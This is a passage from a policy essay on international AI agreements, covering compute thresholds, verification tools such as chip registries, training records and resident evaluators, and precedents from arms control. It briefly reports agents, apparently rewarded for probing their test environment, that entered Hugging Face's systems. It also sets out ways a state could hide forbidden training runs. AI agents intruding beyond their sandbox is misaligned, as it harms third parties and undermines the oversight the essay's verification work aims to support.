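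Political interest is also growing. In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Guterres reminded the Assembly that Cold War rivals had created ways to avoid misunderstandings and manage escalation (ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). Bessent similarly said that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

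Agreement is much harder to reach when one side would lose its advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump allows the current talks partly because Trump believes America is ahead. If so, a closer race could end the talks when both sides would need them most.

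China may suspect that a limit on computation is meant to preserve the American lead, while the United States may suspect that China would sign a treaty and then train models in secret. Better inspection can reduce the American fear but not the Chinese one, because even a cap that both sides obey favours the country with the better models when it starts. A treaty might therefore have to compensate the country that is behind, for example with access to chips for approved uses.

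Diplomacy is also slow. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit, governments extended them to 2028. The Council of Europe's AI convention still lacks most of the ratifications it needs. Even if a treaty on frontier models took only three years, AI could by then complete software tasks 35 to 500 times as long as it can now, at the rate of progress the UN Panel cites. The trend may not last, but a treaty with fixed technical limits could be obsolete before any state ratified it.

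Governments have acted faster when they kept the first step small. The United States and China, for example, announced their incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public. A short agreement that lets a technical body update the details might therefore succeed where a complete treaty would fail, but governments would be agreeing to rules they haven't seen.

### Who would hold the power?

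An agreement strong enough to prevent loss of control would give somebody a great deal of power. Guterres says AI is driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), by which he means one to a few companies and individuals. A treaty could move some of that power back to governments, but perhaps only to a few of them. Officials who decide who may train advanced AI could favour their own companies, or keep the best systems for their armies and police.

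The *If Anyone Builds It* draft tries to limit this danger. It would give the five permanent members of the Security Council seats on its own 15-member council, but no veto. Eight votes would be enough for most decisions if everyone attended. If all five permanent members walked out, the ten elected members would still form a quorum. The rules would therefore let smaller countries order inspections in the United States or China, but either could refuse to admit the inspectors, and it is hard to see who would force it to.

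Smaller countries have leverage as customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the ability to switch off an AI system to be a condition of buying it. Barbados could demand this without waiting for a treaty, though it would have more bargaining power as part of a group of buyers. The switch would protect Barbados from a system it had bought, but not from an AI agent that attacked its banks from abroad.

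### Would two countries be enough?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. If both governments enforced the same limits, they would cover most of the immediate risk without needing the consent of 190 other governments. Two governments can also negotiate faster and share sensitive information more safely than a conference of all UN members.

Guterres objects that AI cannot be governed "by a handful of countries" (UN News' *Guterres* (2026)). As a point about fairness, this is hard to dispute, since people everywhere would bear the consequences of a mistake. But an unfair agreement could still be effective. Barbados would be safer under an agreement it had no part in than under no agreement, provided that the two powers used it to prevent accidents and not to divide the benefits of AI between themselves.

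A two-country agreement would lose its effect as others caught up. If American and Chinese companies stopped for three years, a company elsewhere that was 18 months behind would catch up halfway through the pause and could then overtake them. Companies might also move their research to a country with cheap electricity and no limits on their work. Models with public weights would give newcomers a head start.

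The two governments could delay this by controlling chips, but they would need help from the Netherlands and Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A workable agreement might therefore begin with the United States and China, add the few places that supply the hardware, and open to everyone else before a third country reached the frontier.

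Current arrangements fall far short of this. Premise 5 holds for declarations, which most states will sign, and for a hotline between the two leading powers, but not yet for any limit on what a developer may build. The easiest improvement would be to define what counts as an incident for the hotline. For example, the two governments could agree to include any AI agent that enters a computer system in the other country without permission, and each could require its developers to report such a case within a day. Neither side would have to reveal how its models work or give up any lead it has.

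## Checking and enforcing agreements

The fourth premise of the case for regulation is that governments can check compliance and enforce the rules. National regulators can search offices, question staff and take owners to court. Agreements between states are harder to check and enforce, because an international inspector needs the host government's consent. There may also be no victim to report a violation when a rival state trains a forbidden model inside its own data centre, whereas a company that finds a foreign AI agent on its servers can report it.

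### Counting chips instead of checking alignment

States would sign an agreement to get AI systems that act as people intend and that people can stop, but nobody can yet measure those properties reliably. Ideally, states would ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to build or use. Scher and Thiergart (2024) think the field understands AI safety too poorly for safety cases, so their report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, uses a limit on training computation as a proxy. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California.

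Computation is a convenient proxy for risk because it needs chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure without agreeing on what good behaviour is. More computation also tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm if it is misaligned. Speed limits work in much the same way, since police can measure a car's speed but not its driver's attention, and inattention is more deadly at high speed.

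Compute can fail completely as a proxy for danger. Suppose two developers each train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations under a limit of 10²⁶. Both comply, even if one of them rewards its agents for probing the test environment, as OpenAI did by accident. An inspector who counted chips at OpenAI in July 2026 could have found every one in its place while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Even perfect proof that a model stayed under the limit would not show that the limit addresses the danger, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

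No instrument can identify a misaligned AI model in the way that arms inspectors' instruments could identify a banned missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked alike from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by physical measurement.

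### How large a forbidden training run would be

The number of chips a training run needs is the total computation divided by what one chip does in the time available. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, but achieves only 40% of that in practice. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The developer needs about 32,000 chips, which draw about 45 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

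Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most undisguised data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Their cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have even one tower. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

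That limit comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that wanted to cheat would try to disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the example. They report that the research group Epoch AI could trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and the forbidden run needs about 3% of those.

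The developer could also split its chips among seven networked sites of about 6.4 megawatts each, all below the satellites' limit. Training across distant sites is slower, and the published examples of models trained this way are much smaller than frontier models. The developer could instead use 10,000 chips at one site and wait 290 days.

### Thresholds that wear out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the amount needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement each year. If that continues, the forbidden run shrinks quickly:

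| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

After three years, the site could use air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary data centres of about the same size, and a detection method wrongly flags 1% of them. If the method also flagged the site breaking the agreement, inspectors would have to visit about 100 compliant sites to find it.

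The estimate is uncertain because Ho and his colleagues put the halving time between about five and 14 months, which means the developer might need between about 220 and 5,400 chips after three years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also cites evidence that some important improvements have different effects at small and large scales, so a small cluster may benefit less than the average suggests.

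A fixed limit therefore permits more dangerous models every year. After three years, a developer could stay just below 10²⁶ operations and get a result that would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ today. To keep forbidding what the limit forbids today, states would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10²⁴. The lower limit would be harder to enforce, because states would have to regulate many more companies and look for much smaller sites.

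Frequent revision solves only part of the problem, because it keeps the limit accurate without making small sites easier to find. Scholefield and colleagues compare a proposal for yearly meetings with one to revise thresholds every couple of months. With threefold progress a year, a limit that was right in January would be three times too generous by the end of the year. If officials revised it every two months, it would never be more than about 20% too generous.

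Developers can also get around a limit on training without breaking it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways that other researchers have identified. A developer can improve an existing model with a small amount of further training, teach a new model to imitate a stronger one, enlarge a model after its first training run, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Treaty drafters can close some of these gaps by counting further training separately, as the If Anyone Builds It draft does. Limiting how long a finished model may compute would also require monitoring its ordinary use.

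### What inspectors could use

No single method would reveal every violation, so most proposals combine several.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who has each new chip, and where | Needs engineering, but no new science | Misses chips sold before it began |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a known site holds | Possible now | Needs the host's consent and many inspectors |
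| Records of computation | What the chips were doing | Needs research | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Devices outside the chip | Network traffic and power use | Perhaps months to build, but untested against a state | Inspectors must interpret the data correctly |
| Meters inside the chip | Operations performed | Years away | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
| Resident evaluators | How a developer works day to day | Long used in nuclear power | They may see commercial and military secrets |
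| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Possible now | Someone has to know and be willing to talk |
| Intelligence | Secret projects and false declarations | In use now | Agencies may be unable to show their evidence |

A registry would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. This is feasible because TSMC dominates production and only three firms make the fast memory that advanced chips need. Someone would still have to find the chips made before the registry began, because inspectors can count only the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten see finding these older chips as the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds drop.

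Counting doesn't show what a chip is used for. A data centre that answers customers' questions can also train a forbidden model. Records of computation could reveal this in four steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights. It gives inspectors a short code calculated from each copy. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but a different copy would produce a different code.
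2. The inspectors pick some stages of the training at random.
3. A data centre that both sides have built and guard reruns those stages, and checks that each saved copy really leads to the next.
4. The inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what all the chips could have done in that time.

The last step has to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. The forbidden run needs 2.9 million, or 8%, so inspectors have to account for more than 92% of the chips' time. If progress cuts the computing needed threefold each year, after three years the run needs only 0.3%, and inspectors have to account for 99.7%. If the developer covers the run with false records, inspectors need to rerun about 37 randomly chosen records today, and about 1,000 three years later, for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

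Chips could also help verify their own location. A server in a known place would send a chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide system of this kind would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Meters that count operations inside the chip would take much longer to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips contain them. If efficiency tripled every year for even the shortest of these periods, the run in the example would need fewer than 80 chips. That trend may well not last, but meters look like a poor basis for an agreement that states need soon.

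Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, prefer devices outside the chip. China would have little reason to trust a secret meter in an American chip, and nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The United States and China could jointly build a simpler device that records network traffic and attach it to chips they already own. Harack and colleagues think engineers might do this within months, though they admit many questions about cost and large-scale use remain open.

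They conclude that states couldn't verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. They judge verification for AI-enabled weapons to be "very limited" now and expect it to still be limited after five years. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would also be hard to check, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other inspect a targeting system to see whether an officer really decides.

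Some researchers contributed to more than one of these reports, so the reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has yet tried the full set of methods against a government determined to cheat. Scher and Thiergart point out that giving inspectors more access can often replace monitoring technology. A state that lets inspectors live at its data centres needs fewer devices than one that lets them visit twice a year. For cases where inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes switching them off and checking that they stay off. This is easy to verify, but it would seriously harm a country whose hospitals and banks use those chips.

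National regulators need much less. Cloud companies already record who uses which chips and for how long, for billing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from such data with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to deceive it. To enforce a threshold against its own companies, a government can compare these records with their declarations and prosecute companies that lie.

### Research that needs few chips

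An agreement that limited only chips would let researchers continue to improve training methods, which makes thresholds less effective over time. Some drafts therefore restrict research too. Scher, who also works at MIRI, describes 28 ways to check compliance with such a rule. About half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes many more chips, so inspectors are more likely to notice those tests.

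People are easier to find than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier. Resident evaluators could work alongside them, as Amodei has proposed for American companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident evaluators are one of the few ways to learn about alignment itself. An evaluator at OpenAI, for example, might have asked about the agents' message board, which counting chips could not reveal.

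Whistleblowers can reveal sites that no evaluator knows about. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. If each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure that year, compared with 18% for a project of 20. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

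Intelligence agencies can look for chip purchases, unusual hiring and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. An AI treaty could accept this kind of monitoring and forbid each side to interfere with it, as nuclear arms treaties since the 1970s have done for satellites and similar methods.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, look for signs of loss of control itself. Monitors could collect conversations in which users report deceptive behaviour, or look for AI systems that make unexpected connections to outside servers. This evidence relates more directly to the purpose of an agreement than any count of chips does. But Bollinger and colleagues say that monitors can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone, because companies hold the most useful records.

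### Whether treaties change what states do

Detecting violations, even perfectly, is of little use if violators face no consequences. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the evidence on treaties in general. They gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

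Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security mostly did not. Among the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to make those less successful treaties more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments considered normal rather than through slow legal processes.

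This is discouraging for an AI treaty based only on reporting. It doesn't prove that penalties would make such a treaty work, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep. Averages across so many subjects are also weak evidence about a particular design. A treaty that nearly every country has joined is especially hard to study, since few countries remain outside it for comparison.

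When a country breaks a trade agreement, a country harmed by the breach can raise its own tariffs in response, without waiting for a world police force. An AI treaty could partly copy this advantage. Trager and colleagues' proposal to cut uncertified states off from chips and AI products works on the same principle.

### Bombs, germs and refrigerators

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer had very different results.

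| | NPT (1970) | Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | A limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detecting cheats** | Fairly easy at large plants; harder at secret ones | Very hard | Easy, from the air | Fairly easy for large runs, harder each year |
| **Who could cheat** | The few states able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Any state with good laboratories | A fairly small number of chemical producers | A few companies and states now, many later |
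| **Substitutes** | Nuclear power, and protection by an ally | Other weapons | Other chemicals, at a bearable cost | Weaker or specialised AI |
| **Sanctions** | The UN Security Council can impose them | A complaint to the Security Council | Trade bans with outsiders | None yet |
| **Result** | Nine states have nuclear weapons | A vast secret Soviet programme | About 99% of the chemicals phased out | Unknown |

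President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Fewer did, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American and Soviet protection of their allies. The treaty's inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the inspectors' tools as a possible model for AI governance.

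The comparison with nuclear agreements works well for large data centres, which resemble enrichment plants in size and cost. It weakens over time, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. The NPT also let five countries keep their weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the countries that are ahead. In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which they understood only after the Gulf War of 1991. Counting chips at declared data centres could be falsely reassuring in the same way.

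The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its own industry and defence research. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of workers. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. With so many people involved, each person's chance of talking must have been far below the 1% in the example above. Workers who are frightened or isolated may not expose a violation for years, even when many of them know about it.

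AI research that uses only a few chips is already hard to monitor, more like biological research than nuclear weapons development. If efficiency keeps improving, training a dangerous model will become hard to monitor too.

The Montreal Protocol succeeded under easier conditions. Companies could make substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals it phased out, a fund helped poorer countries pay for them, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Anyone with the right instruments could also measure the gases in the air, and so detect cheating or confirm that it had stopped. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there acted, and emissions fell again.

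The supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of ozone-depleting chemicals was, so cutting off countries outside an agreement could be a powerful sanction. But a forbidden training run is harder to detect, because it doesn't release a telltale gas as banned chemical production did. The substitutes are also less satisfying, since a country that wants better medical research may accept a specialised AI system, but one that wants to be ahead of its rival will not.

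### Enforcement against a great power

The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council sanctions, so neither has much to fear from them. The most likely penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. This deters a government only if it expects to be caught before it has gained a lead that makes the penalty irrelevant. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. Inspectors who visited a data centre once a year could miss a whole 90-day training run.

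A state can also openly leave an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. START provided for detailed inspections, but either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START, in 2023, and the United States could not make it resume.

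Withdrawal would be especially dangerous with AI if the treaty had left the chips in place to run permitted models. A government could start training on the day it left and finish 90 days later. States could reduce this danger by keeping some of the chips in neutral countries or fitting them with locks that need both sides' approval to open. No prototype of such a lock exists. Both measures would also make a government depend on its rival for computers that its economy may need every day.

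Premise 4 therefore holds fairly well for national laws that are based on the amount of computation or require a monitor to be on. It could hold for some years for an international limit on very large training runs, if governments built the necessary equipment. It doesn't hold for a promise that AI systems will be aligned, because inspectors wouldn't know what to measure. It is also weak wherever a great power no longer wants to comply.

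Politics may delay work on verification. Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. Governments might then want inspections within weeks, but most of the equipment would take years to build and test. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures now. A chip registry should come first, because inspectors may later have to search for every chip sold before the registry exists.
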